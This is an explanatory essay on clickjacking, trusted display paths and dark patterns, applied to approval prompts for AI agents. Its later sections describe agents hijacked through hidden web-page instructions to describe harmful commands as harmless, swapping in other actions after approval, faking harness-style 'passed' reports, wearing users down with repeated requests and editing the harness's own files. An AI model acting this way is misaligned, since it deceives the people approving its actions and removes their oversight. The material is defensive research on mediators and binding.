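*The Line of Death* (Lawrence, 2017) explains that someone who controls a block of pixels can make it look like anything, including part of the browser. A web page can even contain a picture of a whole browser window with a false address bar. In 2007, when Lawrence worked on Internet Explorer, visitors from a large financial company brought a printed screenshot of such a page. Nobody in the company's information security department had been able to tell it was fake, but Lawrence could because the pictured window was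 styled like an older version of Windows.

An attacker can exploit a genuine security dialog by controlling when it appears. In *Race conditions in security dialogs*, Ruderman (2004) found a weakness in Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera that depended on human reaction time. A malicious page could get the user to type a word or double-click, and trigger the dialog halfway through. The next keypress or click, which the user meant for the page, would select "Yes". People who typed and clicked quickly were the most vulnerable, because they acted before they could react to the dialog.

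In 2008, Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman drew wide attention to clickjacking, in which an attacker gets a person to click one thing while they believe they are clicking another. In an interview published by CGISecurity (2008), Grossman said they had discovered the technique about a year and a half earlier, and that browser makers had reportedly known of it since 2002. Hansen and Grossman postponed a conference talk after Adobe told them that one of their demonstrations relied on an unknown flaw in an Adobe product. Dark Reading reported in *Adobe releases Flash Player workaround to defend against clickjacking attack* (2008) that another researcher published a demonstration on 7 October that took control of a visitor's webcam.

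A typical attack places an invisible Facebook "Like" button over a visible button that offers a free iPad. The visitor tries to claim the iPad and instead recommends the attacker's page to their friends. The "Like" button is real and the visitor clicked it, so Facebook has no obvious reason to reject the click.

### Three properties of a reliable click

Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, define three guarantees that an attacker has to break:

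- **Target display integrity** means that users can fully see and recognise the thing they are about to click. An attacker breaks it by hiding a payment button, or by covering the amount and the recipient while leaving "Pay" visible.
- **Pointer integrity** means that users can rely on the cursor they see to choose where their input goes. An attacker breaks it by hiding the real cursor and drawing a false one elsewhere.
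- **Temporal integrity** means that users have enough time to understand what they are clicking. An attacker breaks it by swapping in a different button just before the click, since people typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a visual change.

Huang and colleagues exclude social engineering, in which an attacker persuades someone to click a button that the system displays correctly. If the attacker surrounds a "Like" button with pictures from a charity, a visitor may misunderstand what they are recommending, but they can see the button and intend to click it.

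### The 2012 experiments

To measure how often such attacks work, Huang and colleagues recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They offered each person 25 cents and randomly assigned them to one of 27 groups. They analyzed 2,064 of the participants, excluding repeat participants and people in the Facebook conditions whose login they could not confirm. The buttons were harmless copies.

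The researchers tested three attacks. In the first, a false cursor tricked people trying to skip a loud video advertisement into clicking "Allow" on a webcam request. In the second, a request for access to the person's Google account appeared between the first and second clicks of a double-click. The third used a fast clicking game with a false cursor, in which a "Like" button eventually appeared under the real cursor.

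| Attack | Condition | Clicked the target |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | Ordinary page, no attack | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Webcam | Attack, no defence | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Webcam | Custom cursors disabled | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Webcam | Screen freezes when the pointer comes within 20 pixels of the request | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Double-click | Attack, no defence | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| Double-click | Button inactive for its first 250 milliseconds | 2 of 91 (2%) |
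| Double-click | Button inactive for its first 500 milliseconds | 1 of 89 (1%) |
| Double-click | Button inactive until the pointer enters the request from outside | 0 of 88 (0%) |
| Game | Attack, no defence | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Game | Freezing, 500-millisecond delay and pointer re-entry | 12 of 73 (16%) |
| Game | The same, plus a 500-millisecond delay after the pointer enters | 3 of 73 (4%) |

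*Percentages are rounded from the counts. The game figures include only people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button.*

The webcam attack was probably more effective than its 43% success rate suggests. Only about half of the participants tried to skip the advertisement on the ordinary page. If the same share tried during the attack, it succeeded against about 84% of those who tried.

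The defences look much less effective if every click in the game is counted. With the strongest combination in the table, 45 of 73 people still pressed "Like". According to the logs, many had noticed the button and moved the pointer around it for several seconds before clicking. In another version of the game, the researchers openly displayed the button as the next target, and 83 of 84 people clicked it. Players had learned to press whatever appeared, including buttons labelled "great" and "awesome". The defences greatly reduced accidental clicks but could not stop people from deliberately clicking a button whose meaning they had learned to ignore.

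Participants were also unreliable witnesses. Some told the researchers that they had not clicked "Like" when the logs showed that they had.

These rates may not apply to everyday browsing. About 84% of the participants were under 35, the game offered a $100 prize, and people doing a quick paid task may click more freely than they would at home. The comparisons between groups are more reliable because people were assigned to them at random. The researchers simulated the defences on the test pages, and their prototype browser did not yet include those that protect the pointer.

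### Browser defences and their limits

Ross and Gondrom (2013), in *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options*, describe an instruction that a website can send with a page to stop the browser from displaying it inside another site's page. Browser makers began to support it in 2009 and 2010. It suits a shop's "Confirm Purchase" page but not a "Like" button, which is meant to appear on other sites. Some browsers checked only the outermost page, so a hostile page nested between two pages from the same site could escape the check. The instruction also does not cover separate windows, so the double-click attack was able to open Google's real account-access page in its own window even though that page blocked embedding. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) found clickjacking protection on only about 15% of the sites it analysed.

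A browser can instead compare what is on the screen with what should be there. Huang and colleagues' defence, InContext, takes a screenshot of a sensitive button just before delivering a click. It then draws the same button on a blank surface and cancels the click if the two pictures differ. On five real buttons and dialogs, this added at most 31 milliseconds. InContext works only if the website marks which buttons are sensitive, and it does not detect a false cursor elsewhere on the page.

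Later browser designers settled for a rougher check. W3C's *User Interface Security and the Visibility API*, a draft web standard, rules out pixel-accurate comparison because it is hard to do efficiently and can leak information from one site to another. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* describes a feature that lets a page check whether a button is completely visible and unaltered. The browser may report "no" for a button that a person can see clearly, such as one that is 99% opaque, but it must never report "yes" for a covered one. Chrome has offered this feature since 2019 and Edge also supports it, but Firefox and Safari do not, according to Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking*.

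Delays protect against clicks that come too soon. In response to the attack that Ruderman found, Firefox kept the "Install" button inactive for three seconds. Some users set the delay to zero because they thought its purpose was to make them read the dialog. *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, from the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, recommends a delay of about three seconds for full-page warnings and 500 milliseconds for small dialogs. A delay doesn't guarantee that the user has looked at the screen. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker could invent a reason for the user to wait with their eyes closed, and they prefer to require the pointer to leave the button and return.

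Browsers also reserve a strip at the top of the window where web pages cannot draw. Lawrence's title refers to the boundary below this strip. The strip is not entirely safe, because an attacker can choose the page title, icon and address shown there, and a page in fullscreen mode can cover it altogether. Chromium's developers also found in their own research that users do not understand the boundary well and pay more attention to familiar designs and logos.

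According to Chromium, clickjacking between websites is now "mostly under control", but many of the browser's own dialogs are still vulnerable. The pages that attackers first targeted now have several layers of protection, but each new kind of dialog needs its own protections.

### False screens on phones

Phone screens have less room for reserved areas. *What the App is That?* (Bianchi, Corbetta and colleagues, 2015) examines Android, which then had no trusted sign of which app was on the screen. A malicious app could draw over another app, or wait until the user opened their bank's app and then replace it with an identical-looking login page.

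Android could not simply prohibit these features, because ordinary apps used them too. Facebook Messenger, for example, let people continue a chat on top of another app. Developers could make an app ignore touches while something else covered it. This protected against overlays that passed touches through to the app below, but not against overlays that intercepted them. It also interfered with harmless programs that dim the screen.

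Bianchi and colleagues added an indicator to the navigation bar, the strip of buttons at the bottom of the screen, that showed a lock and the verified name of the company behind the app. A fullscreen app could hide the real bar and draw a false one, so the indicator also included a small picture that the user had chosen from a hundred. The system kept this picture out of screenshots and away from other apps because the protection depended on keeping it secret.

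The researchers tested the indicator with 308 people, who used a simulated phone in their web browsers. Each person opened Facebook four times and judged whether they had used the original app. The app was genuine twice, an ordinary imitation once, and a fullscreen imitation once. The fullscreen imitation showed the wrong secret picture if the indicator was in use.

| | Ordinary imitation detected | Fullscreen imitation detected | All four judged correctly |
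|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Android | 19% | 17% | 2% |
| Indicator, no explanation | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Indicator, explanation and warning of attacks | 69% | 74% | 57% |

The indicator helped a great deal, but almost half of the people who had it still made at least one mistake. An explanation added little. The participants had chosen their pictures only minutes earlier, which may have made them unusually alert. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could differ over a longer period.

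### Applying the properties to agents

An approval prompt has target display integrity when the user can see everything they are approving. If the invoice agent wants to delete 14 files and the prompt has room for only 12 names, the two that matter may be below the edge of the box. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes attackers filling a prompt with harmless text until the dangerous part moves out of view. A harness could keep the "Allow" button inactive until the user has scrolled to the end.

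Many coding agents run in a text terminal, where the user approves an action by typing a letter instead of clicking. Pointer integrity here means that the letter answers the question the user is looking at, not a question from another program or from text that only looks like a prompt.

Temporal integrity can fail even without an attacker. Prompts often appear one after another in the same place. A user who clicks "Allow" twice because the program seems slow may approve the second prompt before reading it. A half-second delay, like the one in Chrome, would prevent many of these mistakes. Temporal integrity concerns only the time before the click, so preventing a program from running a different action afterwards requires binding.

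A live view needs similar guarantees. The user has to see the actual page the agent is using, with nothing covering it. If the agent visits a page showing a picture of a browser window, a user watching a small, moving copy of the screen will probably find the fake even harder to spot than the financial company's security staff did. Some views also mark where the agent clicks, and the mark has to match the real position, because "cancel" and "pay now" may be next to each other. The user also needs time to react, so the harness would have to pause before steps that finish too quickly to stop.

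### When the agent writes the text

The comparison with clickjacking is limited in an important way, because a clickjacker is an outsider, while with an agent the party under review may have written the words the user relies on. Weng describes this problem as "the renderer is the adversary". A clickjacker misuses the screen of a program whose own labels are accurate. Facebook's button, for example, correctly describes what it does, and the user would be safe if they could see it properly.

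Suppose a prompt reads "Remove 12 duplicate invoices", but the command behind it deletes 14 files. The text is fully visible, the cursor is real and the user has a minute to read, so all three of Huang and colleagues' properties hold. The user still approves the wrong action. Weng discusses an attack of this kind, Lies-in-the-Loop, in which someone takes control of an agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, and makes it describe a harmful command as harmless. The companies told about the attack classified it as outside the threats their products were meant to handle.

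A false description is closer to the social engineering that Huang and colleagues excluded than to clickjacking. It also does not require an attacker, because an agent that has miscounted files could write one. In the version of their game that hid nothing, almost everyone clicked, so defences that only keep the screen intact are unlikely to help much against false descriptions.

A delay still prevents accidental approvals, but the user spends the extra time reading the same false summary. InContext, which compares the screen with a reference image, has a similar problem because it assumes that the website's own drawing of the button is accurate. If the agent supplies the description, the same false text appears in both images, so they match. The comparison helps only if the harness generates the reference from the tool call, which in effect takes control of the display away from the agent.

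A harness can do the equivalent of refusing to be embedded by drawing its prompts in a separate window, away from the conversation and any web page the agent has open. A hostile page then can't cover the file names, but the description may still be false. A separate window may also fail against an agent that operates the user's own mouse and keyboard, because the agent might move to that window and press "Allow" itself, which a web page normally can't do. Weng therefore requires a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover or answer, and considers it strongest when it is separate from the machine the agent is using. A prompt on the user's phone would qualify if the agent had no access to the phone.

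Reserved screen areas remain useful if the harness keeps the agent's words out of them. Chromium's developers avoid letting Chrome's permission prompts include a website's own explanation of why it wants, say, the camera. People often suggest including one, but an attacker could use it to persuade the user. Lawrence describes how Outlook.com displayed its "trusted sender" notice in the same area as the email, and criminals began putting imitations of the notice in their messages. A harness that puts a green tick beside each verified claim in an agent's report would have the same weakness, because the agent can type a tick. A secret picture would not solve this for an agent that works from screenshots, unless the harness removed the picture from them.

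A strict ban on the agent's words would deprive the user of the agent's explanation of why it wants to run a command. Weng's design keeps the explanation but labels it as untrusted and displays it separately from the facts about the command. Weng did not test whether people attend to the label.

The harness has one advantage over a browser because, in many products, the agent supplies only text and the harness draws everything else. The agent therefore cannot place an invisible button over a visible one. This makes clickjacking by the agent itself difficult, though it can still easily write false text.

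The danger also depends on whether the user has to respond to the display. Chromium's developers worry more about a website covering part of a real permission prompt than about it imitating the whole prompt, because clicking "Allow" on an imitation grants nothing. Clicking on an imitation of an agent's approval prompt also grants nothing, provided that the harness alone decides what runs. But a fake report can do harm without a click. If an agent writes "accounts check: passed" in the style of a message from the harness, the user may believe it and pay the supplier.

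## Trusted display paths: showing the real action and running only that

Even when an approval prompt appears in its own window, the agent may have written the description inside it, and a different command may run after the user clicks "Allow". A trusted display path, which the supervised party cannot alter, prevents both problems. Banks, operating system designers and cryptocurrency wallet makers each built parts of such a path before AI agents existed.

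### A key that only the operating system receives

The US Department of Defense's 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which graded secure computers, required a "trusted path" between users and the system's security software in the higher grades. In grade B2, the path was for logging in, and only the user could start it. Grade B3 extended it to any occasion when users had to be sure they had reached the security software, such as changing the secrecy level of a session. The security software could also start the path in B3, but the path had to be separate from all other channels and impossible to mistake for one of them.

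One way to build such a path is to reserve a key sequence. On Windows, Ctrl+Alt+Delete goes to the operating system, and ordinary programs cannot intercept it. If a malicious program draws a false login screen, a user who presses those keys first will reach the real one. The user doesn't have to judge the screen by its appearance, which most people did badly in Bianchi and colleagues' phone experiment. But there is no protection if the user forgets to press the keys and types a password straight into the false screen.

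An agent's approval prompts resemble grade B3, because the software decides when they appear. A harness could follow the stricter B2 rule by queuing requests until the user pressed a reserved key. The user would then know that any prompt that appeared without that keypress was fake. This would work only if the agent could not press the key itself, and agents that operate the user's keyboard might be able to.

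### What you see is what you sign

A trusted path connects the user to the right program, but that program could still display something other than what the user is authorising. People who work on digital signatures have faced this problem for decades. A digital signature is a code that a program computes from a document and a secret key, and it lets others check that nobody has changed the document since. The signature covers the document's bits, but the signer sees only what a program displays from those bits.

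Weng describes the requirement "what you see is what you sign" as a faithful match between what the screen shows and the content the person signs, and credits it to a 2008 paper by Jøsang and AlFayyadh.

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. A contract might contain a small program that displays a different price next month. The signature would still be valid because the bits had not changed, but the text would no longer match what the signer had read. The requirement therefore needs a fixed rule for turning bits into a display, and a format simple enough to have only one reading. A plain list of file names is close to such a format, unlike a spreadsheet full of formulas.

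### Codes tied to one payment

The amount and the payee matter most in an ordinary payment. A simple one-time code from a bank contains neither. It shows that the customer has the right phone, so it would still work if someone changed the payee after the customer read the screen.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties the approval of a payment to its details through a rule called "dynamic linking". The bank or other payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the approval code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The provider may accept each code only once and must protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering.

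The requirement is looser for a batch of payments, where the code has to be specific only to the total amount and the list of payees. Suppose a firm approves €400 for Hale Ltd and €4,000 for its landlord. If someone swapped the two amounts, a code tied only to the total and the payees would still be valid. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, raised the practical difficulty that one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. A code can easily cover that many, but few people would read them all.

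### Hardware wallets

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the secret key to a cryptocurrency account. The user's computer prepares a transaction and sends it to the device, which displays it on its own screen and signs it only when the user presses a button on the device. According to Weng, the details reach that screen directly from a protected chip, bypassing software that an intruder could alter. Even if malicious software makes the computer display a false address, the device shows the address it is about to sign.

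This works well for a simple transfer, which the device can show as an address and an amount. Other transactions send instructions to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, and the device may show those instructions as a long string of letters and digits. Approving data that the device cannot show in readable form is called blind signing.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and a smart contract required at least three people to sign any transfer. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website from another company, Safe{Wallet}, and signed them on separate devices.

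Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers altered Safe's website after compromising a developer's computer. The site worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money out of the targeted wallet. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that investigators from the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's systems and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

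| What the signers dealt with | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Safe's website | A routine transfer to the correct address |
| Hardware wallet's screen | Technical fields, or a request to sign blind, depending on the device |
| The transaction they signed | An instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet |

The first row is partly inferred from the altered code, but a signer's account supports it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he said the website showed the right address and that he had not checked the data on his hardware wallet.

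It is uncertain whether checking would have saved the money. Rivas and colleagues compared the expected and actual signing requests as they appear in MetaMask, a browser wallet that can connect to a hardware wallet. The requests differed only slightly, and people cannot read the raw data, so a signer could easily mistake one for the other. The most important difference was in the operation type field. A signer who understood that field might have stopped, but Bybit had previously sent a legitimate transaction of the same type, so even an expert could have accepted it. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also lists hardware wallets' inability to show the full meaning of a transaction among the causes.

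The separate device did part of its job by signing the same data it received, even though the attackers controlled the website. It failed because it could not turn that data into a sentence such as "this hands over control of the wallet". Requiring three signatures added little protection, since all the signers relied on the same website and would have had the same trouble reading their devices.

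Trail of Bits recommends decoding transactions on a second, secured computer and delaying large transfers so that someone has time to intervene. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler smart contract that permits only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed. The devices could have displayed those transfers in readable form, and the contract would have rejected the attackers' instruction.

### Consent Integrity

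Weng carries these ideas over to AI agents in a property called Consent Integrity. It places a trusted program, the mediator, between the agent and everything the agent can affect. Four conditions have to hold for every action that has consequences:

1. Truthful rendering: the person sees a description that the mediator made from the action itself, with no reliance on the agent's account.
2. Faithfulness: the description includes the facts that matter for security, such as which outside computers the action contacts, whether it reads passwords and what it destroys for good.
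3. Trusted path: the description and the person's answer travel over a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover or answer.
4. Binding: no other action runs under the approval.

At Bybit, the website failed the first condition. A device that showed the true technical fields would have met it but failed the second, because the signers could not tell from those fields what the transaction would do.

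### Why an agent's actions are harder to show

A hardware wallet receives a finished transaction, and the untrusted software runs on a separate machine. An AI agent under supervision usually also writes the description of its own action, so the mediator must ignore that description and produce its own.

The mediator must also work from low-level events, such as a command, a file change or a network request. If the invoice agent calls a delete tool with 14 file names, the mediator can display the names. But if the agent runs "python3 tidy.py", the command doesn't show that files will be deleted, so the mediator has to read the script and work out what it would do. The script might choose its files only as it runs, for example by deleting every invoice older than a certain date. The mediator would then have no list to display when the user has to decide.

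Weng's prototype reads such scripts and decodes commands that contain encoded text. It also tracks where files came from, so it can warn the user before the agent runs something downloaded from the internet. However, it can explain little of what a compiled program does, because such a program consists of instructions for the processor.

How hard it is to show an action clearly depends more on how many kinds of action the system permits than on whether it is a wallet or an agent. Weng says wallets have an easier task because people can understand a transaction after "light decoding". That is true of a plain transfer, but even experienced signers could not read the Bybit transaction.

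No mediator can explain every action, so Weng settles for a more modest guarantee: if the mediator cannot classify an action, it marks the action "uninspectable" and asks the user. The target is zero silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs although the mediator neither showed the relevant fact nor gave a warning.

### An approval for 12 files

Binding can be shown with the invoice folder. Suppose the user sees a list of the 12 duplicates and approves their deletion. The harness writes the action in a fixed form, with the name of the tool followed by the full file names in alphabetical order, and stores a hash of it with the approval:

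approved = H("delete", file 1, file 2, … file 12)

Just before anything runs, the harness computes the hash of the call that the agent has actually made. If that call lists 14 files, the result is:

requested = H("delete", file 1, file 2, … file 14)

The two hashes differ, so the harness refuses to run the call. The agent has to make a new request, and the new prompt lists all 14 names. Sorting the names alphabetically lets the same 12 files match even if the agent lists them in a different order. The hash is also stricter than an approval for "12 files", which would let the agent delete any 12.

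The approval should also expire, and it should work only once, so that an agent with permission to pay Hale Ltd £400 can't make the payment twice. In Weng's test, the prototype refused all three attempts to substitute another action after approval. The test shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often such substitutions happen.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten programs that run agents. In eight, they could measure whether an approval was bound to a specific action, and in four of those the action could change after the user approved it. They also built a gateway that stores the exact action the user approved and runs only that copy. In their tests, substitutions after approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session and never succeeded when the gateway bound it to one action.

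Binding an approval to an exact action doesn't ensure that the user has the information needed to judge it. That information may lie in earlier steps, so a prompt can describe the current step accurately and still leave it out. Better hashing cannot fix this. For example, the agent could ask to delete 12 files and later ask to delete the two invoices. Each approval would cover exactly what its prompt listed, but the user would also need to know that the invoices have no remaining copies. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) considers the general problem, in which an action that looks acceptable alone completes something the user had ruled out.

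### Missed dangers and constant prompts

Weng tested the prototype on two collections of commands compiled by other people. One lists ways to misuse ordinary programs, and Weng generated 1,330 commands from it. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use, covering 6,503 programs.

| Result | 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
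| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |

*The 8.9% is the remainder after subtracting the other two results for ordinary commands.*

The 10.0% consists of 133 commands, which varied in seriousness. Weng describes 21 of them as a genuine gap in the analysis. Another 85 wrote to temporary folders, 19 created files that would be dangerous only if a later step used them, and eight were basic operations such as making a folder.

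The prototype interrupted 90.0% of the misuses, but it could name a danger in only about a third of those cases. In the rest, the user would learn that the prototype could not explain the command. Ordinary commands produced a prompt even more often, 95.9% of the time, so a user could infer almost nothing from a prompt alone about whether a command was dangerous. A named danger is more informative, since it was over three times as common among the misuses as among ordinary commands. The collections of misuses and ordinary commands cover different programs, so these comparisons are rough.

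Both problems come from the trust list, the set of programs whose actions may pass without a prompt. All 133 silent passes went through programs on that list. For 83.4% of the ordinary commands, the program's absence from the list was the only reason for the "uninspectable" label. Adding a text editor to the list would spare the user many pointless questions, but some editors can also start other programs, and the mediator might then let those through.

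A session of 59 actions picked at random from the ordinary collection of commands would prompt the user about 57 times. Real sessions would probably produce fewer prompts, because agents rely heavily on a few common programs, while the collection includes thousands of rare ones.

Better analysis helps somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise more kinds of sensitive reading and writing, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng expects that avoiding the trade-off would require watching what programs do as they run, because inspecting commands beforehand will always leave some that the mediator has to trust or question without knowing what they will do.

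### What Weng assumed, and what others have built

Weng built the binding and the part that analyses and describes commands. The design also needs a mediator that no action can bypass and a channel to the user that the agent cannot interfere with, but Weng assumed these rather than building them. The prototype never supervised a working agent, and no people took part in the tests. The results therefore show how well the program classifies commands if the rest of the design works.

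Two later projects implemented more of the trusted display path. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) added a mediator to a web browser that an agent operates. Before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the real recipient and amount from it and displays them in its own interface, where web pages cannot draw. It checks the action again just before sending it.

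In tests with several models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time when the agent needed no approval. Asking for approval with a description taken from the web page reduced this only to 72%, while the new card reduced it to 0%. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% without any approval step. A simple program stood in for the user and refused every action the card marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore means that either the card flagged or the browser blocked every attack the agents attempted. Real users might still approve some of the flagged attacks.

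The browser's task was easier than that of Weng's prototype. A payment form has separate fields for the amount and recipient, so the mediator can read the important facts from those fields. Finding them in a command is harder because a command can do almost anything the computer allows.

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built runs on a separate machine and sends its own description of the requested action to the user's phone. They tested it with attacks in which the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description, even against a simulated approver who compared it carefully with the task, and 3% of the time when the gateway wrote it.

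With a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details, 20% of attacks got through when the display showed only the amount and the payee, as a bank might, compared with 6% when it showed the full action. Those two facts may be enough for a bank transfer, but an email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient.

The phone itself made no measurable difference. A prompt on the user's own computer worked equally well, as long as trusted software drew it. A second device may still be useful, because it guards against tampering with the computer's display, which the simulated attackers never attempted.

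### A faithful display can be misunderstood

Consent Integrity guarantees that the user receives a true description, but Weng leaves open whether the user will understand it. The case of the Bybit signers shows why that understanding matters.

Decoding a signing request helps users decide whether to approve it. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) asked experienced wallet users whether they would sign simulated requests. People with a standard screen made the right decision 67.9% of the time. Those who also saw a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk rating were right 84.2% of the time. They were less likely to sign a request for unlimited spending (9.8%, compared with 36.5%) but more likely to sign a harmless login request (86.3%, compared with 61.5%), so they had not merely become more suspicious.

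About one in six people who were shown the explanations still signed a phishing request. The study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the coloured rating, and participants had no real money at stake. The sample size is unclear because the paper reports 128 participants, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

A user may also ignore the trusted facts and read the agent's own explanation, which Weng's design keeps on the screen. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the explanation labelled as untrusted, no fewer than when the agent wrote the entire prompt. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. However, the explanation made almost no difference when 15 AI models acted as approvers. They caught 98% of attacks when they read the gateway's description and 30% when they read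 the agent's. Nobody ran the same comparison with people, so whether to keep the explanation is a matter of judgement.

The AI approvers' results matter in their own right because products increasingly let an automated check approve actions. Such a check is much more useful if it reads the real action instead of the agent's account of it. But the models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they were shown the gateway's description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, whose messages contained placeholder text that the models flagged as suspicious.

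### Trusting the program in between

The mediator is also software, so a user who relies on it is trusting another program instead of the agent. Safe's website was such a program. Bybit's signers relied on it to show them what they were signing, and attackers defeated it by compromising a single computer outside Bybit.

The exchange can still be worthwhile because a mediator can be small and follow fixed rules, so other people can inspect it and test it repeatedly. That is much harder with a large AI model. The 1985 criteria required the trusted part of a grade B3 system to be small enough to analyse and test. Weng's prototype has about 500 lines of code. The gateway from Kodathala and colleagues has about 5,600, which is still short enough for a team to review.

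Kodathala and colleagues also used a program that checks mathematical proofs about security designs. It confirmed that nothing could run through their gateway without the user's approval of that exact action, as long as the user decides from the trusted description, an attacker cannot register a device in the user's name, and the page displays the description accurately. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, the program found an attack.

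A weak point of using a phone is the assumption that the web page has not been altered. The phone's security chip signs a code that represents the action, but the page displays the action. If someone altered the page, the user could read one action and sign another, much as happened at Bybit. A device that displays what it signs on a protected screen avoids this, provided it can make the action readable.

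The agent must also be unable to modify the mediator. A coding agent that runs under the user's account may be able to edit the harness's files, including the code that displays the prompts. Running the mediator under a separate account or on a separate machine prevents this, as long as the agent cannot bypass the mediator. A complete action log depends on the same condition.

### How many prompts are too many

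Prompts for nearly every command would cause approval fatigue, however accurate their descriptions. An agent can also wear a user down by asking repeatedly. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited. It still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when the gateway allowed only a few requests per minute and locked the agent out after three refusals. These rates depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire, but the researchers found no such limits within a session in any of the seven agent programs where they could measure them.

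Banks reduce approvals by exempting small payments. Under the European Commission regulation, they may skip the extra check for an online payment of up to €30 if earlier exempt payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The running limit prevents someone from splitting one large payment into many small ones. A harness could use similar limits for purchases, but there is no obvious equivalent for files, because two invoices may matter more than 200 temporary files. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as an open question where to set the threshold for asking a person.

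Giving the agent narrower tools would reduce the number of prompts and make the remaining ones easier to understand. If the invoice agent can delete files only through a tool that accepts a list of names, the harness can display those names, flag any file that would have no copy left, and bind the approval to that list. It can let the agent read and compare files in that folder without asking. Rivas and colleagues proposed a simpler smart contract for Bybit for the same reason. Narrower tools suit invoices, email and payments better than programming, where an agent often has to write and run commands that nobody anticipated. For those commands, the designer still has to choose between letting some dangers through and showing users prompts that explain very little.

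## Dark patterns: displays that are accurate and still mislead

A trusted display path keeps the agent from altering the screen, but the screen's designer still decides which facts come first, which button is larger and what happens if the user does nothing. These choices can lead the user to approve something they would otherwise have refused, even when every word in the prompt is true. The company that makes the harness often makes the model too, and may prefer users who rarely interrupt.

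Researchers call such a layout a dark pattern, a term the designer Harry Brignull introduced in 2010. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) applies it to cases where designers use their knowledge of human behaviour to build deceptive features that are not in the user's interest. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a design that benefits an online service by "coercing, steering, or deceiving" users into decisions they might not make if fully informed and able to choose alternatives.

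A dark pattern can work through order, emphasis, defaults and effort alone, without imitating something the user trusts as spoofing does. Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them. They found deception in 234 of the patterns, or about 13%. A "limited-time" discount that starts again whenever the page reloads is deceptive. A shop that reveals an extra charge only at the end of checkout may have said nothing false, but the buyer has already spent time on the order. The true number was probably higher, because the search covered only text and would have missed tricks with colour or size.

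### How much a layout can change decisions

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how strongly these designs affect people. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults answered a survey and were then offered a data protection plan, free at first and with a monthly fee later. The participants did not know the plan was fictitious. Each saw one of three versions of the offer, assigned at random.

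| Version | How a person could refuse | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Click "Decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | Choose "Other options" instead of a preselected, "recommended" acceptance, then refuse on further screens | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | Do the same, then sit through timed pages about identity theft and refuse again | 41.9% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance, and raising the monthly fee did not significantly change it. Only the aggressive version angered people, so a company using mild dark patterns might receive few complaints. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked particularly well, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance.

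These offers went to shoppers, so the rates would not be exactly the same for people supervising an agent. But someone answering an approval prompt is also expected to give a quick yes or no, and wants to get on with something else.

### Dark patterns in oversight displays

Suppose the invoice agent asks to delete files and the harness displays "Delete 14 files?" with the names hidden behind a small arrow. The number is correct, and the user can open the list. But the two names that matter are out of sight, and the user has no particular reason to look for them. *The dark side of UX Design*, a website from Gray's research group, UXP2, describes a similar pattern called sneaking, which includes delaying information relevant to the user.

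The buttons can add to the problem. If "Always allow" is large and bright while "Look first" is a grey link to another window, one click approves every later deletion, but a careful review takes several. Mathur and colleagues call a design asymmetric when it puts unequal burdens on the available choices. The harness could increase the asymmetry by preselecting "Always allow", so that a user who only presses Enter also gives up all later prompts.

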